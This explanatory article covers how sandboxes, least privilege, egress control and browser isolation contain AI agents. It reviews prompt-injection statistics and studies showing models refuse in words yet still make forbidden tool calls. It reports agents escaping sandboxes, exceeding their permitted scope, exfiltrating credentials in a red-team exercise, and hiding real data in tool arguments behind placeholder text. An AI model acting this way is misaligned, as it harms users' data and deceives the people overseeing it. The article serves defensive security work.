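# Sandboxing AI assistants: what isolation protects against and what is lost without it

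## What is a sandbox, and why does an AI assistant need one?

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. Engineers built sandboxes long before AI assistants existed, to run software from people they had no particular reason to trust. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the Java applet as a widely used example. An applet was a small program that came with a web page, ran on the visitor's computer, and usually had no access to the visitor's files or network.

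AI assistants began to need sandboxes when they began to take actions. A chatbot that only writes text can advise someone to delete the wrong folder, but that person still has to delete it. Many assistants now run commands, open web pages and edit files themselves, often without a person checking each action first.

### How text turns into action

The large language model at the centre of these assistants takes in text (and often images) and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, does everything else. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a single request through such a system. A user asks for a spreadsheet of next week's weather forecast. The harness builds a long prompt from the request, the assistant's standing instructions, any stored information about the user (here, a location) and a description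 of each available tool.

The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names the weather service and specifies the city and next week's dates. The harness recognises the format, contacts the weather service, adds the answer to a running list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The model then calls the spreadsheet tool with the figures. The harness writes the file and adds a note that the write succeeded. On the next pass the model produces an ordinary sentence for the user and no tool call, so the loop ends. An agent is a language model running in this kind of loop, making tool calls, receiving the results and choosing the next step.

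Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's equivalent developer guide, *Function calling*, includes a sample tool for sending email, but the function behind it only prints the recipient and the message on the programmer's screen. The model could produce exactly the same tool call if the function did send mail, so whoever writes the function decides what the call does.

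The sandbox is often set up by someone outside the company that made the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what four large vendors offer to developers. For Anthropic's command-line tool, Anthropic supplies the format of the call, and the customer supplies the machine that runs the command and any isolation. Anthropic does run some other tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution. In that comparison, only OpenAI sold developers a ready-made isolated environment with files and a command line.

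So the protection varies a great deal. *Planarian* (2026) describes sandboxing as "an optional safety feature" of the harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of coding agents, found that some have no sandbox while others run everything in isolation, and that there is no agreed standard for agents that work interactively with a user. One program in the collection, Agentless, never lets the model issue arbitrary commands. Its harness only parses the model's text, which leaves much less to contain.

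### Hosts, containers and other terms

The host is the computer that a sandbox or an unsandboxed agent runs on, including all the files and accounts on it. If someone installs a coding assistant on a work laptop, the host is that laptop, including its saved passwords and client documents.

Programs reach files and the network by making requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Krzyzanowski (2020) explains in *Application Sandboxing* that a program can't affect anything outside itself without such a request, so checking the requests is enough to control what it does there. An application sandbox, as Krzyzanowski uses the term, leaves the program's view of the computer unchanged and adds rules about which requests will succeed.

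A container gives a program a separate view of files and running processes but usually shares the host's kernel. The most common set-up, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), starts a new container for each task, runs the agent's code inside it and destroys the container at the end. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is separated from the host by software called a hypervisor. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the only parts of the host visible from inside are the folder the user selected and a settings folder. A program that exploits a kernel flaw from inside a container may gain control of the host, whereas one that does so inside a virtual machine controls only that machine's kernel and must still get past the hypervisor.

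Egress control limits where a program may send data, often through an allowlist of permitted domains. IronClaw, one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, lets its sandboxed tools contact only the web addresses on such a list.

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its access. An agent that can only read a company's database has a smaller blast radius than one that can also change the records. Anthropic reports that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to consider a year earlier.

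Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's, or as if they were the user's. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to summarise a software project whose introductory file contains a hidden instruction to do something else.

### Least privilege and confinement

Most of sandboxing rests on two ideas from the 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and each needed protection from the others' programs. One is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check when a privilege has been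 misused. Pirch and colleagues apply the principle to agents, pointing out, for example, that a weather tool has no need to read private email.

In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a system should refuse access by default and grant it only with explicit permission. This principle explains why engineers prefer a list of permitted addresses to a list of forbidden ones. A missing entry on a list of permissions makes a legitimate action fail, and a user soon complains, whereas a missing entry on a list of prohibitions lets a forbidden action succeed, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

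Least privilege does not stop an assistant from leaking data it needs for its task. An assistant that summarises email has to read the email, and could then pass it on. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the same difficulty two years earlier, for a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Even if the program can read only what the customer gives it, it could still leak that data to the program's owner. Confinement means letting the program use the data while preventing it from releasing the data.

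Lampson listed ways in which a program might leak information. It could write a file where the program's owner can find it, send a message to another program, or encode information in the bill for its services. It could also vary how hard it worked the computer, so that a second program could read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because it was not intended to carry information. A program forbidden to call any other program cannot leak, but Lampson considered that rule "quite impractical". He proposed instead that a confined program may call another only if the other is trusted or also confined. Giving an agent a tool that connects to the outside world raises the same problem.

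Two of his remarks apply almost unchanged to AI assistants. The first is that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself, so a developer can confine a language model without understanding how it works. The second is that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results behind, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Anthropic describes the same problem with agents, where a poisoned tool result steers the agent into sending data out and the log shows a successful, authorised request.

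### Three sources of harm

Lampson's customer was worried about one adversary, the owner of the borrowed program, but an AI assistant can do harm for other reasons too. OpenAI's Operator is an agent that uses a web browser by looking at screenshots and controlling a cursor and keyboard. The *Operator System Card* (2025) groups its risks by source: the user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a harmful mistake, or a website may be hostile. Anthropic uses nearly the same categories for its own products but defines each somewhat more broadly.

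Users can cause harm deliberately or carelessly, for instance by telling an agent to run a destructive command they do not understand or to skip a check that annoys them.

The model itself can make mistakes. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and that Claude models have occasionally escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

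Finally, outside attackers can use prompt injection, which requires only that the agent read something the attacker wrote. They can also use conventional methods to attack the harness and the network software around it.

A sandbox handles all of these in the same way, because its limits do not depend on the reason for a request. If a password never enters the sandbox, no careless user, inventive model or hostile web page can extract it from there. But a sandbox does not prevent an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. The five serious errors in OpenAI's test all happened in places the agent was supposed to have access to, such as a mailbox or a food-delivery order, so a sandbox would presumably have allowed them all. OpenAI addressed these errors mainly by having Operator ask the user before completing such actions, which it estimated reduced the risk by about 90%.

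### What a model tends to do and what it can reach

Developers can make an agent safer in two broad ways. They can influence the model's behaviour through training, written instructions and classifiers (smaller programs that look for suspicious inputs or actions), or they can limit what the agent can reach. Anthropic says the first group of measures shapes only what the agent tends to do, because a model's output is probabilistic.

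Prompt-injection attacks now succeed much less often. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had at some point worked on earlier versions. The model failed in 62% of them without mitigations and in 23% with them. Anthropic reports that in a later, different test, attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. The 5–6% figure seems more relevant to an agent that constantly reads pages written by strangers. A model that refuses a request in conversation may also still carry it out once it has tools.

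In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send stored login credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic's defences on the model's side depend on what the user wants, and the instruction had come from the user, so there was nothing unusual for a classifier to catch. Egress control would have stopped the transfer, and a limit on which files Claude could read would have kept the credentials out of reach.

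Pirch and colleagues conclude from such results that the model should be treated as wholly untrusted, as an operating system treats its users, and that security rules should hold even when an attacker controls all of the model's output. They found that many agents keep their security rules in text files that the harness adds to the prompt. These rules guide the model but don't enforce anything, and text that arrives later can override them.

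Restricting an assistant's access also makes it less useful. When Claude runs code for a user of Anthropic's chat website, it uses a temporary container on a remote server. Anthropic describes both the damage Claude could do there and what it can accomplish as minimal, because the container has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. Most of what people want from an agent requires some access that could also do damage, so the developer has to choose how much to give. The developer then has to address the remaining risks by working on how the model behaves.

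### Where assistants have run

Assistants' access has grown in stages. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was a web page that returned text, and browsers already isolated web pages from the rest of the computer. Companies then gave assistants remote containers to run code in. The coding agents that *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) groups as "Codex-style" still run each task in a cloud sandbox, with its own copy of the files and restrictions on the network.

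Operator, released in January 2025, could click and type on live websites, but it used its own browser (OpenAI, 2025). Agentic browsers, which followed later that year, have an agent built into the browser a person uses every day, where they are already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank.

Other agents run directly on the user's computer. AutoGPT, an early and much-discussed agent, was already doing so in 2023, so the order here is only roughly chronological. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works with the user's files, command line and network connection, and Anthropic has had to add an operating-system sandbox to replace the isolation that a remote server used to provide. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, connects to local files, email, calendars and other accounts, and can install extra abilities written by strangers. By May 2026 it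 was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 published vulnerabilities in it, five of them critical.

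## Is a model that refuses in words also safe when it can act?

A model that refuses in words is not reliably safe when it can act. Three groups of researchers reported in 2026 that language models sometimes decline a harmful request in writing and still make the tool call that carries it out. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and on the wording of its standing instructions. Recent models are much harder for attackers to hijack than those of a year ago, but an agent acts so often that failures accumulate even at a low rate.

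### The same command in a chat window and in an agent

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to free up space on a laptop, and the model mistakenly produces a command that deletes the folder containing the user's photographs without asking for confirmation.

In a chat window, the command is a line of text. To delete the photographs, the user has to read it, decide to trust it and paste it into a command window, using an account with permission to delete the folder. The user might recognise the folder's name, look the command up first, or get distracted and never run it. Most harmful text does damage only if someone reads it, chooses to use it and has the means to do so.

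In an agent, the model may write exactly the same command as in a chat, but inside a tool call. The harness runs it and deletes the folder, probably before the user has read the first line of the reply. The model may then report that it has freed up forty gigabytes. Its behavior is the same in both cases, but in the agent nobody has to read the command or agree to it before it runs.

In a sandbox that contains only a copy of one project folder, the command would fail because the photographs wouldn't be there to delete. An approval prompt would again let a person stop the command before it runs, as long as that person reads the prompts.

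### Harm that needs no tool

No sandbox contains text that does harm without a tool call, and dangerous knowledge is the clearest case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This help consists of explanations, which an assistant can still give from a perfectly sealed sandbox because its purpose is to deliver text to the user.

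The help that models give is growing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the later Mythos 5.2 on a task involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But graders have so far scored none of the plans above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

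Anthropic handles this risk by filtering answers and restricting access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

Persuasion can involve both text and actions. A model can write a deceptive post using only text, but it needs tool calls to open a hundred accounts and publish the post from all of them, and egress control could block those calls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers both. In long conversations about influence operations, the model handled requests less well than its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic separately tested how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert campaign.

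Bad advice can also cause harm without tools. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because a chatbot recommended it suffers the same harm whether or not the chatbot can open files. The person deciding whether to act on a chatbot's answer is a safeguard only if they can recognise the harm and don't want it, which rules out both a patient who trusts the advice and someone who wants to poison another person.

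Developers therefore need models to refuse some requests in text, however good the sandbox is, and have trained them extensively to do so. This training would be more useful if it also made models refuse when they can act.

### Refusals accompanied by forbidden calls

Before 2026, researchers already had reason to doubt that a model that refuses in words is also safe when it can act. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a browser agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

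In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often models refuse a request in words but still take the forbidden action. They gave six models the role of an assistant in one of six settings: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law or computer infrastructure. Each setting had four or five imitation tools, which returned invented records containing planted personal details. The models received seven harmful requests per setting, five of them using a known technique for getting around safety training.

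The standing instructions came in three versions. One was neutral, a safety version told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and a tool-encouraging version told it to call tools proactively. With repetitions and other variations, the experiment produced 17,420 usable runs and cost about $120 in fees.

Fixed rules in ordinary software determined whether a call was forbidden, so this part of the scoring did not depend on another model's judgement. Every run on a harmful request fell into one of four categories. The table gives the share of runs in each category for two of the models under the instructions that encouraged tool use.

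| Outcome | Forbidden call? | Final text | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | Anything | 16% | 74% |
| Gap | Yes | Refuses and shows no personal data | 28% | 4% |
| Leak | Yes | Shows personal data | 54% | 15% |
| Other unsafe | Yes | Neither refuses nor shows personal data | about 2% | about 7% |

Under these instructions, GPT-5.2 refused in text without revealing personal data in 266 runs. In 211 of those runs (79%), it had also made a forbidden call. The rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models (Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7).

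The GPT-5.2 figure is the worst result in the experiment, and it covers refusals only. More than half of that model's runs ended in a leak because it complied, which doesn't count as a gap between words and actions. A model that never refuses has a gap of zero, so the share of runs without a forbidden call is a better measure of safety.

The safety instructions helped every model. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with them and 31% with neutral instructions. Even so, in 219 runs across the six models, the model refused in words but also made a forbidden call. About half of these runs were in the legal setting, where talk of privilege and confidentiality seems to readily trigger refusals without stopping the call.

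The model's intent is hard to judge from these results because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final text, which a model writes after its tool calls have finished. A model might query a database, find patient records in the result and only then decline to pass them on. That run counts as a gap, just like one in which the model never meant to withhold anything.

Of the 219 cases, 167 involved a single forbidden call, which Cartagena and Teixeira find hard to explain as exploration. They also argue that the call is the violation, because in a real system the query goes out as soon as the harness runs the call. This seems right to us for a payment or a deletion, which a later refusal can't undo. If the query only reads data, a later refusal at least keeps the data from the user.

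A model can also score well by hardly using tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other models. But Claude made no tool call at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Not acting is a good response to a harmful request, but these results give little reason to think that Claude chose its calls more carefully than the other models once it started using tools.

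The tools were also simulated, with no login or server-side checks, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on what the models would attempt than to a forecast of the damage they would do.

### What happened when software blocked the calls

In a third of the runs, Cartagena and Teixeira had software block the forbidden calls and remove personal data from the tools' results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the software, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than 10–13 percentage points. Under neutral instructions, however, leaks fell in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points.

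In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt to get around its safety guidelines and that it would follow proper security practice. It then proposed to proceed and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and requested four sets of live credentials. The blocking software stopped all four requests. In the runs without that software, the same calls would have succeeded.

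An automated keyword search put 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs in a category for roughly this kind of reasoning, where the model acknowledges a risk and then acts anyway. The search was crude, and Cartagena and Teixeira call the analysis exploratory. Still, it suggests that an agent running without a sandbox may act as if a sandbox will contain any harm.

In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote placeholders in its text where sensitive details would have gone, but put the real values in the arguments of its tool calls. A person checking only the text would have thought the data was safe.

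### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the problem of order by collecting the refusal and the action in separate runs. They wrote 2,304 prompts covering finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. In each set, one prompt made a request in plain chat, one made it with tools available, and one added pressure or jailbreak-style wording to the version with tools. Among the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, they counted how many led to an unsafe tool call in the matching run with tools.

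They tested five models whose weights anyone can download, on 384 harmful sets each.

| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls more than twice as often. A developer comparing only their chat refusals would not have seen this difference. Model size didn't predict safety much better, since Llama is by far the largest of the five models and falls in the middle.

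Most of the gap was already there when the user asked normally, without applying pressure. Safety instructions narrowed the gap in every model. Gemma's fell from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's was still 39% with the instructions.

Command R's low figure has the same weakness as Claude's in *Mind the GAP*. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The prompts with tools also named the tools the model was supposed to use, so they differed from the chat prompts in wording as well as in what the model could do. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also recorded the tool calls without executing them and ended each test after one step, so they could not observe whether a model would change its behavior after seeing a result.

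In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small downloadable models a single tool that fetched the text of a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a real page on the subject. Nawal and colleagues say a model "admits" a request when it calls the tool, before seeing anything the tool returns.

Of the models' harmful calls, 33.6% came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. This share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B, which rarely called the tool, to 47% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. The model had not yet seen the page, so the refusal can't have been a reaction to its content.

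Fetching a public web page does no damage in itself, so this is a weaker test of dangerous action than a payment or deletion would be. But when a harmful request led to a tool call, the final response was harmful 74.5% of the time, averaged across the models.

Mistral-7B's results also show that blocking tools is not enough. The model made no tool call on 273 of the harmful requests, but in 64.5% of those cases it gave a harmful answer based on its training, which a sandbox would not have prevented.

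### Does refusal training carry over to tool calls?

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model generates text and selects tools through partly separate internal processes. Developers have mostly trained models on ratings of their written answers, so the training might affect text generation more than tool selection. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiment measured only behaviour.

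Gupta and colleagues measured refusal using the models' internal states. A model's internal state as it processes a prompt is a long list of numbers. They averaged this state over harmful chat requests and over benign ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a rough "refusal direction". The refusal signal for any prompt is how far the model's state lies along that direction.

In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available. A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls. Given one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run would have the weaker signal 76–86% of the time.

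Restoring the signal to its level in chat removed only 13–34% of the unsafe calls in four models, so the weaker signal does not fully explain them. In Gemma it removed 90%, but Gemma had made few to start with. Most of the improvement came from models that stopped calling tools altogether, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were still unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than what it does when it acts.

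To test refusal training directly, Nawal and colleagues trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with answers. The training included no tool calls, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the later test.

Three models then called the tool less often on harmful requests. The rate fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and all three still used the tool on at least 94.9% of benign requests. So training a model to refuse in words can make it act more safely.

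The other four results are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious with both harmful and benign requests. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for benign requests, and Qwen2.5-7B began producing tool-call markers repeatedly. Nawal and colleagues trained each model once with the same recipe, so a better recipe might well have worked on more of them.

Some text safety transfers to tool calls in some models, and a developer can't tell how much without testing the calls directly. Given the later experiments, the claim in the subtitle of *Mind the GAP* that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls looks too strong.

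These results also come from models that are small or no longer current, and newer ones may behave differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so its low refusal rate may partly be a side effect of reducing needless refusals.

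### Why a small failure rate matters

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a day, which changes what counts as a low failure rate. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. For 1,000 attacks, it is about 63%.

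A prompt injection attempt occurs only when an agent reads hostile text, and most pages it reads are not hostile. The model can make its own errors in any action, however, and the error rate isn't always small. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs.

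Real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan, a security company, runs tests in which attackers try repeatedly to hijack a model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attackers' success rates against that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. To show how much the lack of independence matters, the table compares these figures and the earlier ones for Opus 4.7 with what the formula predicts from the rate for a single attempt.

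| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |

The measured figures are all lower than the prediction, even though the attackers of Opus 4.7 could adapt as they went. Rounding could explain part of the difference for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.05% would give 4.9%, but the difference for the older models is much too large to come from rounding.

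The likeliest explanation is that failures cluster. Imagine that 6 of every 100 test scenarios have a weak spot, which an attacker hits on 2% of attempts, and that the other 94 scenarios never fail. The average success rate on one attempt is then 0.12%. After 100 attempts it is 5.2%, close to what Anthropic measured. (These numbers are invented for illustration, and other combinations would fit equally well.)

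Clustering lowers the risk for most users but raises it for a few. In the invented example, someone whose agent has the weak spot faces an 87% chance of a successful attack within 100 attempts. An attacker who finds wording that works can also reuse it against other people who run the same model in a similar way.

The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Attackers targeting Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

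Later models do considerably better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They never succeeded in 129 scenarios with a browser agent, but if each scenario is a single independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

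Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. It also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's results differ widely by type of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that its latest models had saturated the usual robustness tests, so the company trained a model to invent stronger attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that the attacking model delivered directly in chat. When the instructions were hidden in material that an agent processed, such as emails, web pages or files, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two rates come from different tests and are not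 strictly comparable, but the attacks agents face are mostly hidden ones.

All of these figures are averages over a particular set of attacks, so a developer can learn little from them about the worst attacks. One such attack, in Anthropic's exercise with the tricked employee, nearly always worked.

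## What did the browser protect against when the assistant was only a web page?

The credential theft in Anthropic's exercise would have failed against an assistant in an ordinary browser tab, because a web page can't open the file that held the credentials. A page also can't start programs on the computer, read other tabs or look up passwords the browser saved for other sites. Browser makers developed these limits to contain hostile websites, and they applied to chat assistants because those were web pages too. The limits come from several layers, each of which blocks something different.

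### The process that draws the page

In older browsers, a single program fetched pages, decoded images, ran the pages' scripts and stored the user's passwords, all with the user's full access to the computer. An attacker who found a flaw in the image decoder could use it to read the user's files or install software.

In 2008, Barth, Jackson and Reis described a different design in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Google Chrome, divides its work between processes, which are running programs with separate memory. A rendering engine reads the page's code, decodes its images and runs its scripts. A "browser kernel" (not the operating system's kernel) keeps the cookies, history and passwords, contacts the network and manages the window. Because the rendering engine handles untrusted content, Chromium runs it in a sandbox with very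 few privileges.

The first version relied on Windows, which checks a process's security token before letting it open a file or another protected object. Chromium gave the rendering engine a token that failed almost every check, so the engine had to go through the browser kernel for nearly everything. For example, it could not draw in the window, so it produced a picture of the page, which the browser kernel copied to the screen. The browser kernel also received keystrokes first and forwarded them to the engine only when the user was typing into the page.

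Barth and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows of an unpatched flaw and can get the user to visit a page. They wanted to stop that attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user types into other programs, or stealing files. To estimate how often Chromium's design would work, they examined 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched over one year, and worked out which part of Chromium each would have affected.

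Of the 129 flaws, 54 let an attacker run any code they liked. About 70% of these (38) would have been in the sandboxed rendering engine and 11 in the browser kernel. Barth and colleagues could not classify the other five. Eight of the 11 kernel flaws came from passing badly checked input to the operating system. Some part of a browser always has to pass input to the operating system, so more sandboxing would have done little about those eight. Counting other browsers' old flaws is a rough way to measure security, as Barth and colleagues acknowledge, but the count suggests that the sandbox was around the right part of the browser.

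Before Chrome's first release, the team also found a flaw in the software that parses a common data format. It let a hostile page request addresses it should not have been able to read. The browser kernel blocked these requests when they were for files on the user's disk, which protected the computer. But it fetched pages from other websites, so it did not protect one website from another.

### The files a user picks

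Web pages sometimes need a user's files, for instance when someone attaches a photograph to an email. Chromium treats choosing a file as permission to upload it, so it doesn't ask the user to confirm each upload. The browser kernel displays the file picker and records which files the user chose, and even a rendering engine controlled by an attacker can upload only those.

The permission lasts as long as that rendering engine runs, often until the user closes the tab, and it allows the engine to send the file to any website. But someone who attaches a contract to a chat gives the page only that contract, not the rest of the folder. The browser kernel also restricts downloads, putting them in a designated folder and refusing certain file names that Windows would treat specially.

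### The same-origin policy

The same-origin policy keeps websites apart inside the browser. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the standard that browser makers follow, gives the example of a bank's page trying to examine the contents of a charity's page. The browser raises a security error because the two pages have different origins.

An origin consists of a scheme, a host name and a port, and two pages share an origin only if all three match. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works through the check for the page `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`, which uses port 80 by default.

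| Other page | Scheme | Host name | Port | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | http | www.example.com | 80 | Yes |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | **https** | www.example.com | **443** | No |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | http | **example.com** | 80 | No |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | http | www.example.com | **8080** | No |

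The browser doesn't compare the rest of the address, so the first page passes despite its different file name. The second address fails because its scheme and port both differ, even though it looks like the same page over an encrypted connection.

The same-origin policy restricts reading far more than sending. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains that, broadly, one origin may send information to another but may not receive information from it. A ban on sending would also ban links between websites, and without those there would be no web. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* gives examples: a page may display an image from another origin, but its scripts can't read the image's data; it may show another site in a frame, but can't read it; and a form may submit what the user typed to another origin.

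The policy also applies only to software. If a user copies an account number from one tab and pastes it into another, the browser treats that as the user's decision. An agent that carries data between sites doesn't clearly fit either case.

### A separate process for each site

For about ten years, Chromium relied on the rendering engine to enforce the same-origin policy. Barth and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who took over a rendering engine could act as any website and collect every site's cookies and all the saved passwords.

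*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google changed Chrome to give each website its own process, even when a page from one site appears in a frame inside another. The more privileged browser process tracks which site each rendering process belongs to and blocks its requests for other sites' cookies, passwords or permissions. It also filters out most of the sensitive data that a page tries to load from other sites.

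Google had planned to put different sites in separate processes to deal with attackers who exploit bugs in the rendering engine. Then, in 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that needs no browser bug. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, which leaves small traces in how long later operations take. A script can use those traces to work out what is stored elsewhere in its own process. If a bank's page is in the same process, the same-origin policy doesn't protect its data, because the script never asks the browser for it. Putting the bank's page in another process keeps the data out of the script's reach, as long as the operating system and the processor keep the processes apart.

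Chromium's developers also assume that attackers will keep finding ordinary bugs. Chromium's *Site Isolation* counts 5 to 15 potentially exploitable bugs in rendering components in each of five consecutive releases, despite years of work to prevent them.

The early results were good, although the numbers are small. In the six months after Chrome introduced site isolation, its developers received two reports of ways around the same-origin policy, compared with nine in the six months before, and site isolation mitigated both. Chrome used 9–13% more memory, and pages took at most 2.25% longer to start appearing.

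A "site" is broader than an origin: it consists of the scheme and the registered domain, so the last two addresses in the table belong to the same site as the original page and may share a process with it. Reis and colleagues chose this definition because up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets different parts of one domain read each other's pages. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, the browser now disables this feature unless a website opts out, so finer separation is often possible but not guaranteed. The protection also excludes images and scripts from other sites, because so many pages depend on loading them.

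Chrome's protection varies by device. On desktop computers, it isolates every site. On Android phones with at least 2 GB of memory, it isolates mainly the sites where people log in, which would normally include a chat assistant. On the iPhone, Chrome has no site isolation because it has to use Apple's rendering engine. The Hacker News (2021), a security news site, reported that Mozilla had begun rolling out its own version of site isolation in Firefox.

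### Restrictions a site puts on its own pages

Site isolation does not help when the hostile script is inside the victim's page, and Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* excludes such attacks. Websites can reduce this risk by restricting parts of their pages, which is useful for a chat site that displays code a model has just written.

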